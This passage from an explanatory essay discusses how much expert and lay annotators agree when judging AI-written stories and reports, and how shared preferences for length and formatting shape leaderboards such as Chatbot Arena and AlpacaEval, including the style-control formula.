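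This fits Hume's remark that tastes seem equal when works are nearly equal. But the earlier readers had rated stories one at a time, while the students had to pick a winner from each pair even if they had no preference. The students also weren't the practised critics Hume had in mind. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.548 for expert annotators who chose the better of two AI-written stories. One story in each pair came from a small baseline model, so the differences in quality may have been easier to see.

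Experts in other creative fields don't always agree. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) cites a study in which language technology researchers varied significantly in how novel they found AI-generated research ideas. Still, expert judgements of writing aren't random. According to *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), a reward model trained on experts' edits gave scores that correlated with experts' judgements of new texts. The correlation doesn't show whether the model learned what makes writing good or only what experts like.

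### How far law is from the arts

In Lv and colleagues' study, three experts compared each pair of AI-written research reports. They agreed modestly more about law (kappa 0.503) than about the arts (0.348). These values imply that all three chose the same report in about 63% of law pairs and 51% of arts pairs, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random.

Agreement differs by 0.155 between law and the arts. That is less than half the difference between MFA writers and general readers when they judged which passage was better written and the models had only instructions. The studies aren't directly comparable, but this suggests that agreement can depend more on who judges than on the subject.

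The instructions also limited the role of taste, even for arts reports. Lv and colleagues told the experts to judge how well each report answered the request, then its usefulness, completeness and coherence, and to prioritize them in that order if they conflicted. Each expert first had to match the researchers' choices on at least 16 of 20 practice pairs. The researchers wanted the experts to interpret the criteria in the same way, not to share the same taste, but the test could still have excluded people with unusual tastes. The 0.348 doesn't measure agreement about art, because an arts report can also leave out half of what the user asked for.

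### A shared taste for length and formatting

Lv and colleagues also warned their experts not to favour a report because it was longer or had more headings, bold text and bullet points. Annotators who share such a preference can agree with each other more often than those experts did about law. If 90% of annotators prefer a reply with bullet points to the same words in paragraphs, two annotators chosen at random will agree 82% of the time, although the 10% who prefer paragraphs haven't made a mistake.

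Shared preferences of this kind affect public rankings of AI models. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. The site turns the votes into scores using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula. If visitors like long replies, a model can rise in the ranking by writing more. The site's "style control" therefore adds length and formatting to the formula. With length alone, it looks like this:

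P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β·d))

Here, s is a model's score, d is the difference between the lengths of the two replies divided by their combined length, and β measures how strongly visitors favour longer replies. The site estimates β from the votes. If A's reply has 500 words and B's has 250, d is 0.33. If β is 1.2, A would then get about 60% of the votes even if the two models had equal scores. Without the added term, the formula would give A a higher score for the same votes.

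AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares replies, offers a similar adjustment. It estimates how often a model would win if its replies were as long as its rival's.

The raw score describes which replies people chose, and the adjusted score estimates which they would have chosen if the replies had been equally long. Both measure people's preferences, so the adjusted ranking isn't the true one. A long reply may win because it contains details the user needed, and adjusting for length can then lower the model's score unfairly. To find out whether people like headings for their own sake, a developer could show them the same text with and without headings.

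AI judges can share preferences too. In the study of psychological depth, five AI judging setups all favoured stories by models trained to reason before answering. A combination of them chose those stories in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students preferred them only 55% of the time. The combined judge tended to give higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.70 between score and sentence length). The judges may therefore have agreed because of sentence length rather than psychological depth, though the correlation doesn't prove that short sentences caused the higher scores.

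Hume noticed that "florid and superficial" beauty pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. An annotator who sees one reply full of headings and bold phrases may like it, while someone who receives forty a day may come to dislike them. A developer could check by asking regular users again after a month. If most had grown tired of the formatting, the annotators' votes would still accurately reflect their own taste, but they would be a poor guide to what regular users want.
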